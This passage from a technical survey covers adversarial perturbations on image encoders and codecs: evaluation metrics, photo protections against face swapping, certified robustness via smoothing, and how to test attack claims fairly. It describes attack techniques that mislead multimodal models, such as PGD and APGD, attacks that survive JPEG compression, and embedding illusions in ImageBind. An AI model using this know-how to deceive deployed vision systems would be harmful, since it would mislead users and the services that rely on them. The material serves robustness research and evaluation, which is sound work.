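Every row uses the same input pictures, so their PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS are the same too, and only the weights differ. The large effect in the second row depends on a model that had learned to react to the perturbation, so it supports only limited conclusions about the perturbation itself.

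The effect on the ordinary model is harder to interpret because the comparison has no random-noise control. In Gu and colleagues' tests, random changes alone gave an LPIPS of 0.20 to 0.28 between edits, but those tests used different editors and a budget four times as large.

The distance between edits doesn't show what kind of change occurred, either. Kang and colleagues trained another version of the model to withstand removal. After a longer removal attack, its edits showed unstructured texture instead of the intended pattern, but LPIPS could not distinguish the two. They recommend testing whether the protection prevents the misuse itself, since a changed representation or reconstruction doesn't show that it does.

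### Changed outputs and protected identities

Face swapping shows why the test must match the purpose. *SRAP* (Cho, Ko and Kang, 2026) studied perturbations meant to stop software from transferring a person's face into another picture. It measured the PSNR between swaps made from the clean and protected photographs, and the cosine similarity between the person's identity features in the original photograph and in the swap. If the protection works, the identity similarity should be low.

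Cho and colleagues point out that a low PSNR between swaps is not enough, because any damage to the picture can cause it. A blurred or discoloured swap may still show a recognisable person. These are their results for 100 pairs of celebrity photographs, with a budget of 12/255 and a face-swapping model called SimSwap:

| Protection | PSNR of inputs (dB) | SSIM of inputs | PSNR of swaps (dB) | Identity similarity |
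|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.58 |
| PhotoGuard | 28.9 | 0.68 | 32.3 | 0.55 |
| FaceShield | 32.4 | 0.90 | 23.5 | −0.08 |
| SRAP | 37.0 | 0.99 | 25.4 | 0.08 |

PhotoGuard changed the photographs most but protected identity least. It was designed against diffusion models, while SimSwap takes the person's identity from a face encoder. FaceShield and SRAP attack encoders of facial features. SRAP also removes most of the perturbation's fine noise and confines what remains of the perturbation to the 30 per cent of pixels that most affect identity, which explains its high input scores.

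Output PSNR values from different applications are not comparable. Identity was almost completely lost in face swaps even though the PSNR between swaps was 25.4 decibels, while random noise alone led to a PSNR of 20.8 decibels with the SD3 editor. Swaps made with the same target photograph share its background, hair and pose, so most of their pixels should agree even when the face changes. The identity result comes from only one face-swapping model, and Cho and colleagues leave tests with other identity encoders to future work.

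Output PSNR is even less useful for personalisation, in which someone trains an image generator on a few photographs of a person to make new pictures of them. *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* (Ye, Chen and Wang, 2025) compared eight protection methods on 50 identities. Output PSNR was 9.2 decibels for models trained on clean photographs and between 8.2 and 8.9 for those trained on protected ones.

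The PSNR values barely differ because no particular photograph is the correct output. A new picture of someone has a different pose and background, so PSNR is already about as low as between two unrelated pictures and can't fall much further. FID, which compares sets of pictures, rose from 200 to between 329 and 381.

Scores that need no reference picture disagreed. The quality score LIQE, for which higher is better, fell from 2.9 to 1.0 under the FSGM method. BRISQUE, for which lower is better, fell from 9.8 to −3.2, so by that score the protected models' pictures were better than the clean models'. Resolving such a conflict would require visual inspection or a test of whether the person is still recognisable.

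Ye and colleagues measured visibility separately on the training photographs. At 4/255, the eight methods had a PSNR of 38 to 41 decibels and an LPIPS of 0.06 to 0.12. At 16/255, PSNR fell to 27 to 29 decibels and LPIPS rose to 0.39 to 0.46.

### Learned image compression

A learned codec uses an encoder to turn a picture into a latent representation, rounds it, stores it as bits and reconstructs the picture with a decoder. JPEG AI is the first international standard for learned codecs. A latent attack on a codec can spoil the decoded picture, enlarge the file, or do both.

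Kovalev, Bychkov and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring adversarial robustness of JPEG AI*, measured robustness by the loss in reconstruction quality. If C(x) is the decoded version of x, and xₐ is the attacked picture, then

ΔPSNR = PSNR(x, C(x)) − PSNR(xₐ, C(xₐ))

If the codec reproduces a clean picture with a PSNR of 36 decibels and the attacked one with a PSNR of 26, ΔPSNR is 10 decibels. The same difference was computed with MS-SSIM and with VMAF, a video quality score fitted to viewers' ratings. A larger difference means the codec is less robust.

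ΔPSNR compares each decoded picture with its own input, so it can penalise a codec for removing the perturbation. Suppose a codec gives exactly the same output for the clean and attacked pictures, and its clean PSNR is 36 decibels. If the perturbation changes every value by 8/255 and is unrelated to the codec's ordinary errors, the squared errors add and PSNR(xₐ, C(xₐ)) is 29.1 decibels. ΔPSNR is then 6.9 decibels, even though the attack had no effect on the decoded picture.

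Comparing C(x) with C(xₐ) avoids this problem. Kovalev and colleagues compute the similarity of these two decoded pictures under each codec to test whether an attack made for one codec works on another.

Ten learned codecs were tested against six attack methods and Gaussian noise, which was far less effective. JPEG AI was relatively robust, and version 6.1 was more robust than 5.1. Its high-performance setting, which compresses better, was less robust than its basic setting. A codec with a diffusion model as its decoder was the least robust. But the ranking depended on the attack. Two attacks that worked on one codec from 2020 were ineffective against JPEG AI, which was more vulnerable to attacks on brightness alone. These results date from JPEG AI's development and may not apply to later versions.

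The attacks also made compressed files larger, even when they were designed only to reduce quality. Kovalev and colleagues attribute this to the noisy structure of attacked pictures, which takes more bits to encode. Evaluating only the decoded picture would miss this increase.

### Several tasks on one frozen encoder

When many applications share an encoder, a researcher can compute one perturbation and measure its effect on each. Pulfer and colleagues tested a small DINOv2 and found that attacks at the same PSNR harmed classification and segmentation in quite different proportions.

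The same total shift can affect heads differently, partly because they combine the encoder's outputs in different ways. Suppose an encoder produces 256 patch vectors and an attack moves each by a distance of 1, for a total Euclidean shift of 16. The average of the vectors also moves by 1 if they all move in the same direction, but it doesn't move if half go one way and half go the opposite way. In the second case, the output of a classifier that uses only the average wouldn't change, while a segmentation head that labels each patch separately could get every patch wrong.

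Heads also differ in which directions they respond to. For a linear classifier that prefers class a to class b by a margin m, the preference reverses only if

(w_a − w_b) · Δz < −m

where Δz is the latent shift and w_a and w_b are the weights for the two classes. If m is 6 and the difference between the weight vectors has length 2, a shift of just over 3 in the worst direction is enough. A shift of 100 at right angles to that direction has no effect on the choice between a and b.

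Small shifts often have no visible effect on a classifier's accuracy because of its margin, but accuracy falls suddenly once the shifts exceed that margin. A head that estimates depth, the distance from the camera to each part of the scene, outputs a number instead of a class. Even a small shift can change that number a little, so the error tends to grow gradually. In image search, the effect depends on the gallery. A captioning model passes the patch vectors through a language model, so some changes may not affect the caption, while others may produce a fluent description of the wrong scene, as happened with PaliGemma and the three dogs.

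The tasks' scores have different units, and a loss of 10 points may matter more for one task than for another. Averaging them into one robustness score would hide how the effect differs between tasks. A report is more informative if it gives each task's score on clean pictures, on attacked pictures and on pictures with random noise of the same size.

Testing a latent attack on a head may understate the harm that an attacker who knows the head could do, because the attack targets the representation rather than the head's output. *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC* therefore includes a second measure, adversarial accuracy. The researcher trains a linear classifier on a VAE's latent vectors, attacks the input to change the classifier's answer, and counts the pictures whose predicted class stays the same. An unchanged answer counts as resistance even if it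 was already wrong, so the clean accuracy is needed as well. A high adversarial accuracy shows resistance only for that classifier, because the same perturbation may have moved the representation in directions that another head uses.

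## Certificates that limit the latent shift

A failed attack shows only that one optimiser found no large shift. To prove that a representation can't move far, researchers need a certificate, a statement about the encoder that holds for every perturbation within a budget:

d(E(x + δ), E(x)) ≤ s for all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here d is a latent distance and s is the largest shift allowed. A certificate may cover one image x or all images.

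An encoder with a known Lipschitz constant L has the same certificate for every image, s = Lε. It is hard to find an L that is both proven and small. For many networks, multiplying the largest amplification of each layer gives a valid upper limit on L, but the product grows quickly with depth. Researchers have either trained encoders to have a small L or averaged an encoder's output over random noise, which limits the averaged encoder's L whenever the original output is bounded.

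### VAEs trained within a limit

*Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* sets the Lipschitz constants of a VAE's encoder and decoder before training. If the constants are b for the encoder's mean and c for its standard deviation, an input perturbation δ moves the latent mean by at most b‖δ‖, and the 2-Wasserstein distance between the clean and attacked posteriors is at most √(b² + c²)·‖δ‖. Both bounds are certificates for the latent shift, but the paper's own guarantee is about the reconstruction.

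Because a VAE's reconstructions are random, the guarantee is a probability. The average squared distance between a clean and an attacked latent sample is at most b²‖δ‖² + (c‖δ‖ + 2‖σ‖)², where ‖σ‖ is the length of the clean picture's vector of latent standard deviations. The decoder can multiply this by at most a². Markov's inequality then gives, for any distance t,

P( ‖D(zₐ) − D(z)‖ ≤ t ) ≥ 1 − a² [ b²‖δ‖² + (c‖δ‖ + 2‖σ‖)² ] / t²

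If the standard deviations are the same for every picture, c is 0 and the right-hand side no longer depends on the picture. For example, with a = b = t = 5 and ‖σ‖ = 0.1, it is 0.96 − 25‖δ‖². The reconstruction therefore stays within distance 5 with probability at least 0.9 under any perturbation shorter than 0.049. The paper also gives a sharper bound for some perturbation sizes, which raises the limit on perturbation length to about 0.076 if the VAE has five latent coordinates.

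This was the first guarantee for VAEs that developers could choose before training. In the paper's tests on handwritten digits, the Lipschitz constants affected the estimated robustness far more than the standard deviations did. But the method can't certify encoders already trained without these limits, such as CLIP or DINOv2.

### Averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing works with an existing network. Instead of encoding the picture once, the system encodes many copies with different random noise and averages the results:

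Ê(x) = average of E(x + ξ)

where ξ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ in each colour value. From here on, σ refers to this noise. Nearby pictures produce heavily overlapping sets of noisy copies, so their averages can't differ much.

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) extended smoothing certificates from class labels to other outputs. It searches for a small ball that contains at least half of the outputs for noisy copies of the input, and uses the ball's centre as the new output. It then computes how far that centre could move under any perturbation of a given L2 length. The method works with many output distances, so it can also apply to images or sets of objects.

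For encoders whose output always has length 1, Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, proved a simpler result. The smoothed encoder has a Lipschitz constant of at most

L = √(2/π) / σ ≈ 0.80 / σ

To see why, let u be a unit direction in image space and w a unit direction in latent space. As the image moves along u, w·Ê changes at a rate equal to the average of (w·E(x + ξ))(u·ξ)/σ². Because E has length 1, |w·E(x + ξ)| is at most 1. The average of |u·ξ| is σ√(2/π), so the rate is at most √(2/π)/σ. This bound doesn't depend on the number of pixels or latent coordinates.

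With σ = 0.5, a perturbation of length 0.25 moves the smoothed representation by at most 0.40. For comparison, two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart.

The bound is the same for every encoder, even one that maps noisy copies of a picture to vectors pointing in many different directions. The average of those vectors is short, so the smoothed representations of different pictures may all lie close together. A shift of 0.40 could then be as large as the distance between the representations of unrelated pictures. The certificate's usefulness therefore also depends on how stable the encoder's representations are under noise.

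### A bound on cosine similarity

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models via Feature Space Smoothing*, measure this directly. They published the method in January 2026 and later revised the paper. Their Gaussian robustness score compares the encoder's output for a clean picture with its outputs for noisy copies:

S = ½ ( 1 + average of cos( E(x + ξ), E(x) ) )

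S is 1 if noise never turns the representation and 0.5 if the noisy outputs are on average at right angles to the clean one. Their theorem states that, for every perturbation with an L2 length of at most ε,

cos( Ê(x + δ), E(x) ) ≥ 2Φ( Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ ) − 1

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The proof holds the clean representation E(x) fixed and limits how far the score can fall when the noise is centred on the attacked picture instead of the clean one. The score averages a quantity between 0 and 1 over Gaussian noise. Such an average falls fastest when the quantity is 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other, and the picture moves straight towards the boundary. Moving it a distance ε then lowers Φ⁻¹ of the score by exactly ε/σ, so the drop is at most ε/σ for any encoder. This gives a lower limit on the attacked score,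 and hence on the dot product Ê(x + δ)·E(x).

The cosine is the dot product divided by the length of Ê(x + δ). That length is at most 1 because Ê is an average of vectors of length 1, so the division cannot lower a positive value but can lower a negative one. The proof therefore works only where the bound is zero or more, although Xia and colleagues also report a few negative bounds.

Suppose that S = 0.95, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25. Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645, and subtracting 0.25/0.5 leaves 1.145. Φ(1.145) is 0.874, so the cosine is at least 0.75. Solving for the perturbation length at which the bound falls to 0.5 gives the certified radius:

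R = σ [ Φ⁻¹(S) − Φ⁻¹(0.75) ] = 0.5 · (1.645 − 0.674) ≈ 0.49

A larger noise level σ makes the bound fall more slowly as ε grows, which increases the radius. But the encoder then has to recognise noisier pictures, which lowers S and reduces the radius.

The bound compares the smoothed encoder's output for the attacked image with the original encoder's output for the clean one, so it doesn't prove that E itself is stable. A certificate for smoothed CLIP doesn't apply to CLIP run without smoothing, and PGD may still move that model's representation a long way.

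For a system that smooths every picture, it is more useful to compare Ê(x + δ) with Ê(x). The two theorems together bound the angle between these smoothed representations. In the example, Ê(x) has length at least 2S − 1 = 0.9, and the bound of Pautov and colleagues limits the shift to 0.40. The angle is then at most 26 degrees, so the cosine is at least 0.90, compared with 0.75 for the mixed comparison.

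### Certified radii for CLIP

General-purpose encoders don't learn to handle heavy noise, so their scores are low. Xia and colleagues raise S by adding a module, without changing the encoder's weights. A denoiser cleans each noisy copy before it reaches the encoder, and a small network, the mapper, then adjusts the encoder's output. They trained the module on 5,000 medical, cartoon and natural images to bring the noisy representations closer to the clean ones.

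In the first version of the paper, they computed average bounds for 100 ImageNet pictures with a base-size CLIP:

| Encoder | σ | Cosine bound, ε = 0.125 | Cosine bound, ε = 0.25 | Cosine bound, ε = 0.5 | Radius for a cosine of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.62 | −0.06 | 0.31 |
| CLIP with module | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| CLIP | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
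| CLIP with module | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Doubling the noise barely increased the radius for CLIP alone, because the lower score cancelled most of the benefit. With the module, which removes much of the noise, the radius rose from 0.53 to 0.89.

The revised paper, which also covers SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP, reports much smaller radii for CLIP at σ = 0.5 (0.101 without the module and 0.455 with it). A weaker denoiser could explain the drop with the module, but not the drop from 0.33 to 0.101 without it. The revision also uses 10,000 noise samples per picture instead of 1,000, but more samples make an estimate more precise, not systematically lower. A different CLIP model, set of pictures or pixel scale might explain the smaller radii. For instance, noise with σ = 0.5 is relatively weaker if the software first stretches the pixel values to a wider range. In both versions, the module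 increased the radius substantially.

### Certified radii in decibels

A certified radius is an L2 length, so it can be converted into a PSNR. The table below gives PSNRs calculated for a 224 × 224 colour image with values from 0 to 1. A perturbation within a certified radius has at least the PSNR shown.

| Radius or perturbation | L2 length | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, revised paper | 0.101 | 71.7 |
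| CLIP, first version | 0.33 | 61.4 |
| Rounding to 8 bits, typical error | 0.44 | 58.9 |
| CLIP with module, revised paper | 0.455 | 58.6 |
| CLIP with module, first version | 0.89 | 52.8 |
| Every value changed by 1/255 | 1.5 | 48.1 |
| Every value changed by 8/255 | 12.2 | 30.1 |
| Every value changed by 16/255 | 24.3 | 24.0 |

With the module, the revised radius is about the size of the error from rounding each colour value to one of 256 levels. An attack that uses the full budget of 8/255 is about 27 times as long.

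An attacker who has to save the picture as an 8-bit file could change about 13,500 of the 150,528 colour values (9 per cent) by one step each and stay within a radius of 0.455. An L-infinity attack is guaranteed to stay within that radius only if its budget is at most 0.3 of a step.

Other assumptions give similar or smaller certified changes. For a 256 × 256 picture, a radius of 0.455 corresponds to 59.8 decibels. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, the same radius allows half the visible change, and the figure for a 224 × 224 picture rises to 64.6 decibels.

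Smoothing can help well beyond the range it certifies. Xia and colleagues tested LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, with attacks at 16/255. Under the strongest attack, its classification accuracy was 3.8 per cent without smoothing and 87.2 per cent with smoothing and the module. The theorem can't explain this gain, because its bound is useless for perturbations of that length. Like the paper's PGD and APGD results, the gain was measured on particular attacks and doesn't prove robustness to others.

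### Sampling error and computing time

Nobody can compute the exact average over all possible noise, so both Ê and S are estimates from a finite number of noisy copies. A certificate should replace the estimated score with a lower value that the true score almost certainly exceeds. Xia and colleagues describe no such correction for S.

Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded values is likely to be from its true mean, shows how much the correction matters. Suppose that the estimated score is 0.95, σ is 0.5 and the required confidence is 99.9 per cent:

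| Noise samples | Lower limit on S | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Exact average | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 0.931 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.891 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.02 | none |

In the first version, Xia and colleagues used four samples in their main attack experiments because more would have slowed the model. The theorem covers the exact encoder Ê, and an average of four noisy representations can be some distance from Ê's output, so the fast system is not quite the certified one.

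Pautov and colleagues account for sampling error in their certificates. They need the distance from Ê(x) to a fixed point c in the latent space, but using an estimate of Ê(x) makes this distance too large on average because of the leftover noise. They therefore split the noisy copies into two independent halves, subtract c from the average embedding of each half, and take the dot product of the results. The expected value of this product is exactly ‖Ê(x) − c‖². They compute a confidence interval for it and add samples, up to a limit of 500,000, until they can tell which of several candidate points c is closest to Ê(x).

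Certification time grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples. Using a small four-layer network, Pautov and colleagues certified one picture in an average of 0.04 seconds with batches of 1,000 samples and 4.7 seconds with batches of 100,000. Large encoders are slower. Captioning one picture with smoothed LLaVA took 0.53 seconds with one noisy copy, 0.89 with eight and 4.04 with 64. At that rate, 10,000 copies would take about nine minutes. Smoothing only the encoder still takes much less computation than smoothing the whole model, because the language model runs only once.

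Noise can also make the system less accurate on unattacked pictures. In the revised paper, it lowered LLaVA's accuracy from 92.4 to 80.4 per cent. Smoothing with the module recovered much of this loss.

### From a latent certificate to a label

Xia and colleagues use a cosine of 0.5 as the threshold for their radii, but this allows the representation to turn by up to 60 degrees. The revised paper includes a theorem that shows what such a turn could do. Let a be the cosine between the clean picture's representation and that of a caption, and let γ be the certified cosine. When the attacked representation has turned by exactly the certified amount, its cosine with the caption lies within

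γa ± √( (1 − γ²)(1 − a²) )

If a is 0.3 and γ is 0.5, this range runs from −0.68 to 0.98, so the picture's embedding could end up almost perfectly aligned with the caption's or pointing largely away from it. If γ is instead 0.97, the range narrows to between 0.06 and 0.52.

Whether a label can change depends on the closest competing label. Suppose that a system chooses the caption with the highest cosine to the picture. Let a₁ and a₂ be the picture's cosines with the best caption and a competitor, and ρ the cosine between the two captions. The competitor can't overtake the best caption if the certified cosine is greater than

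γ = √( 1 − (a₁ − a₂)² / (2(1 − ρ)) )

γ is the cosine between the clean representation and the nearest direction in which the two captions tie. With a₁ = 0.3, a₂ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.8, γ is 0.987. Replacing Φ⁻¹(0.75) in the radius formula with Φ⁻¹((1 + γ)/2) gives the radius within which the choice of caption can't change. In this example, the radius is positive only if S exceeds 0.994. The earlier score of 0.95, which gave a radius of 0.49 for a cosine of 0.5, is therefore too low to certify the choice of caption.

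Pautov and colleagues made a similar calculation for few-shot learning, in which a classifier has only a few labelled pictures of each class. The classifier averages the representations of each class's pictures into a prototype and assigns a new picture to the class with the nearest one. If c₁ is the nearest prototype and c₂ the second nearest, the distance from Ê(x) to the boundary between them is

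γ = ( ‖c₂ − Ê(x)‖² − ‖c₁ − Ê(x)‖² ) / ( 2‖c₂ − c₁‖ )

where γ is now a distance. No perturbation shorter than γ/L can move the representation across this boundary.

In the paper's theorem and algorithm, however, the distance ‖c₂ − c₁‖ is squared. Squaring it makes the radius too large when the prototypes are less than 1 apart. For example, if they are 0.5 apart and the picture lies exactly on c₁, the boundary is 0.25 away, but the printed formula gives 0.5. If the experiments used the formula as printed, some certified radii could be double the correct value or more.

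Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, consider an attacker who alters the labelled pictures instead of the picture to be classified. Their method, LeFCert, measures the distances between the CLIP representation of a new picture and those of the labelled pictures in each class. It discards the largest and smallest distances and adds up the rest. It also uses the distances to the text of the class name. With ten labelled pictures per class and four distances discarded at each end, only the middle two are added. If an attacker replaces three pictures of a class, these two can move by at most three places in the sorted list, which limits the change in the class's score. The label is certified if no allowed set of replacements can make another class win.

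The basic version lets the attacker change each picture by any amount, so it needs no latent certificate. A variant, LeFCert-L, assumes that each altered picture stays within an L2 distance of 0.1 from the original. It smooths CLIP with σ = 1, so each labelled picture's representation moves by at most 0.08 under the bound of Pautov and colleagues. Another variant, LeFCert-LD, denoises the copies with a diffusion model before encoding them.

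The table shows the share of Tiered-ImageNet pictures that each version both classified correctly and certified, with five classes and ten labelled pictures per class. The first column of results is ordinary accuracy. The times are for the whole test of 50 pictures.

| Version | No pictures altered | 1 altered | 3 altered | 5 altered | 7 altered | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeFCert | 98% | 96% | 92% | 0% | 0% | 5 |
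| LeFCert-L | 84% | 66% | 42% | 20% | 8% | 51 |
| LeFCert-LD | 96% | 94% | 74% | 62% | 48% | 3,678 |

With up to three altered pictures, basic LeFCert certified more labels than the smoothed versions, even though it allows the attacker to change each picture without limit. The latent certificate helped only when the attacker could alter too many pictures for discarding extreme distances to work. It also applied only to very small changes. For a 224 × 224 picture with values from 0 to 1, an L2 distance of 0.1 corresponds to a PSNR of 71.8 decibels.

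## Testing a claim that an attack succeeded

Certificates cover only very small perturbations, so claims about an encoder at ordinary budgets depend on attacks that researchers have run. If those attacks are weak, a poor defence can look effective. Harmless changes to a picture also move its representation, so a poor attack can look effective when the test lacks controls.

### The strength of the attack

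In *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026), the revised version of their paper on certificates, Xia, Ding and colleagues attacked three smoothed encoders with PGD and with APGD, which adapts its step size as it runs. Both attacks minimised the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked representations, and both had full access to the encoder and its added module. The table shows the percentage of 2,500 ImageNet images whose cosine similarity stayed above 0.5.

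| Protected encoder | Attack | L2 budget 2 | L2 budget 4 | L2 budget 8 | L2 budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | PGD | 100.0 | 98.8 | 79.8 | 34.2 |
| CLIP | APGD | 98.0 | 58.2 | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| SigLIP 2 | PGD | 100.0 | 97.8 | 80.0 | 30.4 |
| SigLIP 2 | APGD | 97.0 | 45.8 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| EVA-CLIP | PGD | 38.2 | 8.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| EVA-CLIP | APGD | 30.2 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

At a budget of 8, the protected CLIP withstood PGD on four pictures in five but APGD on only about one in twenty, so someone who ran only PGD would overestimate its robustness. If both attacks use the whole budget, their PSNR is the same, 33.7 decibels for a 224 × 224 picture with values from 0 to 1.

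A test at a budget of 2 would also have missed the problem, because the two attacks give nearly the same result there for CLIP and SigLIP 2. But PGD did slightly better than APGD on EVA-CLIP at a budget of 16. A tester should therefore run several attacks at several budgets and keep, for each picture, the perturbation that moved the representation furthest. The result is still only an upper limit on robustness, because a better optimiser might find a larger shift.

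Smoothed encoders are harder to test because they average over random noise, so the attacker's gradient changes with each draw of the noise. An attacker can average the gradient over many draws, but a tester who uses too few may conclude that the encoder is robust when the attack failed only because the gradient was noisy.

The attack must also target the quantity that the claim is about. Under APGD at a budget of 16, hardly any picture kept a cosine above 0.5 in the protected CLIP, but a classifier built on that encoder was still 86.2 per cent accurate, compared with 86.8 per cent at a budget of 0.5. Xia and colleagues explain that a representation can move a long way without crossing a decision boundary. But their attack was designed only to push the representation away from its starting point, so the result does not show that the classifier would resist an attack on its labels. In *Backbone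 is All You Need*, Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) found that moving the features alone fooled a CLIP-based detector of generated images in 50 per cent of cases, while an attack on the detector's decision always succeeded.

### Comparing attacks fairly

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes recurring flaws in tests of attacks on classifiers. Papers use different models and different measures of success. Public software libraries contain rewritten versions of attacks that nobody has checked against the original code. Some attacks also use much more computation than others because they restart or search for good settings.

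*AttackBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark that gives every attack the same number of passes through the network and records the best perturbation found, even if it isn't the last. For each attack, the benchmark plots the classifier's accuracy against the perturbation budget. A second curve shows the best known result, which is the lowest accuracy that any attack reached at each budget. An attack's optimality score depends on the area between the two curves and reaches 100 per cent when they coincide.

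Cinà and colleagues tested 102 attacks on nine networks. APGD was among the best, but on CIFAR-10 it scored 90.9 per cent with the AdvLib library's code and 26 per cent with the ART library's. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of objective. A report should therefore give the library, objective, number of steps and number of restarts as well as the name of the attack.

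The benchmark's method also works for latent attacks if the curves plot latent shift instead of accuracy. The best known result at each budget is then the largest shift any attack produced.

Testing at only one small budget can be misleading. *FPT-Noise* (2025) proposes a defence that adds noise tailored to each picture before CLIP encodes it. Its main result is a gain of 52 percentage points in accuracy over undefended CLIP, measured against a 10-step PGD attack at 1/255 by an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. The paper also includes tests with AutoAttack and at budgets up to 8/255. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) reports that TTE, an earlier defence that transforms the picture, preserved CLIP's accuracy on clean pictures, but that its accuracy under attack fell to single digits by 4/255 and to nearly zero at 16/255.

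An attacker who knows about a defence can include it in the optimisation, as in the GRILL experiments with a sampling defence for VAEs. Robustness measured against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence applies only while the defence stays secret.

### Random noise of equal length

The simplest control replaces the attack's perturbation δ with a random one of the same size. A tester can shuffle the entries of δ among the pixels, which preserves its L2 length and largest entry except where clipping to the valid pixel range changes values. If the attack moves the representation 20 times as far as the shuffled version does, the effect depends on the direction of δ as well as its size.

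Shuffling turns a smooth perturbation into fine grain, and an encoder may respond differently to the two. The tester can check for this by also adding the perturbation computed for one picture to another, which keeps the perturbation's pattern but breaks its connection with the original picture. If the shift remains large, the attacker has found a perturbation that works on many pictures.

Results vary between draws, so the tester should average several and record the random seed. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026), for example, averages its measurements of DINOv2's response to noise over three draws with a fixed seed.

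The noise should be added to the clean picture, because weak noise moves an attacked picture's representation less than a clean one's. According to *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025), this false stability occurs because the attack has already moved the picture to a point where the encoder responds strongly to changes in one direction, and random noise has only a tiny component in that direction. The argument uses a linear approximation, so it applies only to weak noise.

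### Compression, blur and other ordinary edits

Applying JPEG compression or blur to the clean picture shows how far the representation moves under changes that an application should tolerate. The same changes can be made to the attacked picture to check whether the attack still works.

Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, made both measurements on ImageBind, an encoder that maps pictures, text and sounds into one space. Across 100 clean pictures, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of a picture and its altered copy was 0.97 after a horizontal flip, 0.88 after JPEG compression and 0.75 after blur.

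These values depend on the strength of each edit, so a report needs to give the settings. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) tests CLIP and DINOv2 with nine edits, including changes in brightness and contrast, and varies each edit over a range meant to reflect realistic editing.

Zhang and colleagues made ImageBind assign a chosen wrong label to every picture, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. JPEG compression reduced the success rate from 100 to 5 per cent. They then included an approximation of JPEG in the attack, which still succeeded on 88 per cent of the new pictures after compression. An attack that fails after compression may therefore only need to take compression into account to succeed.

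The average cosine similarity between the embeddings of an attacked picture and its edited copies was 0.37, compared with 0.88 for clean pictures. Attacked pictures were therefore less stable under editing than clean ones, the opposite of false stability. Weak noise leaves most of the perturbation intact, while compression and blur remove much of it.

### Files, resizing and averages

Rounding to 8 bits can undo part of an attack, so the tester should save the attacked picture, load it again, and compute every score from the loaded version.

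The file format can also create a difference unrelated to the attack. In GenImage, a dataset for testing detectors of generated pictures, the real pictures are JPEG files and the generated ones are PNG files. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* removes this difference by re-encoding every picture as a JPEG at quality 95. In an attack test, the clean and attacked pictures should likewise go through the same saving and loading steps.

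Many encoders shrink a photograph and crop it to a square before processing it. Suppose an encoder uses only the central 768 × 768 square of a 1,024 × 768 photograph. An attack confined to that square leaves a quarter of the photograph untouched, so PSNR is 1.2 decibels higher for the whole photograph than for the part the encoder receives. If the attacker instead perturbs the small square after shrinking, no full-size attacked photograph exists, and the test gives little evidence about whether the attack would work on an uploaded photograph. To test an upload, the attacker has to optimise through the resizing step and run the saved file through the application's own loading code.

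Averages can hide very different outcomes. Zhang and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.64 between attacked pictures and copies with a random change of perspective, with a standard deviation of 0.38. Since no cosine exceeds 1, this wide a spread suggests two groups of pictures. In a widely used image library, the random perspective function leaves half of its inputs unchanged by default. If the researchers kept that setting, about half of the cosines were 1 and the rest averaged about 0.29. A histogram would have shown the two groups, and the 10th and 90th percentiles would have hinted at them.

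### Similarity to the target in the attacked encoder

A score that the attack optimised is weak evidence that the attack succeeded. For targeted attacks, that score is often the cosine similarity between the attacked encoder's embeddings of the image and of a text such as "a photo of a dog".

Zhang and colleagues found that an attacked picture's similarity to a false label can exceed any similarity that occurs naturally. In ImageBind, the average cosine similarity between a picture and its own label was 0.29. Attacked pictures reached 0.57 with the false label at a perturbation limit of 1/255, and 0.96 at 16/255.

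A separate classifier then labeled four kinds of picture. Two kinds came from BindDiffusion, which generates pictures from ImageBind embeddings. The perturbation budget was 16/255.

| Picture shown to the classifier | Original label | Target label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% | 0% |
| Attacked | 77% | 0% |
| Generated from the original's embedding | 42% | 0% |
| Generated from the attacked picture's embedding | 0% | 64% |

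The classifier never detected the target in the attacked pictures, but it usually detected it in pictures generated from their embeddings. The attack had changed the embeddings ImageBind passed to other systems without making the target detectable to this classifier in the attacked pictures.

A second encoder is not necessarily an independent check. Pictures made to fool ImageBind also fooled a vision transformer from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, every time, but never fooled OpenCLIP's ResNet-50, which has a different architecture. ImageBind's image encoder started from CLIP's, so the attack probably worked on the transformer because the two encoders have a common origin.

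### Five levels of evidence

*Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (Yang and Zhou, October 2026) separates claims about targeted attacks into five levels.

| Level | What the evidence concerns | Typical evidence | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | The intended target | An entry in a dictionary of concepts | Any change in the picture |
| L1 | Alignment in the attacked encoder | Cosine between the picture and the target text | Recognition by another model |
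| L2 | Recognition by an independent model | Scores from a tested outside classifier | Human perception |
| L3 | Effects on applications | Captions, answers or search results | Human perception |
| L4 | Human perception | A study with a plan fixed in advance | A meaning shared by everyone |

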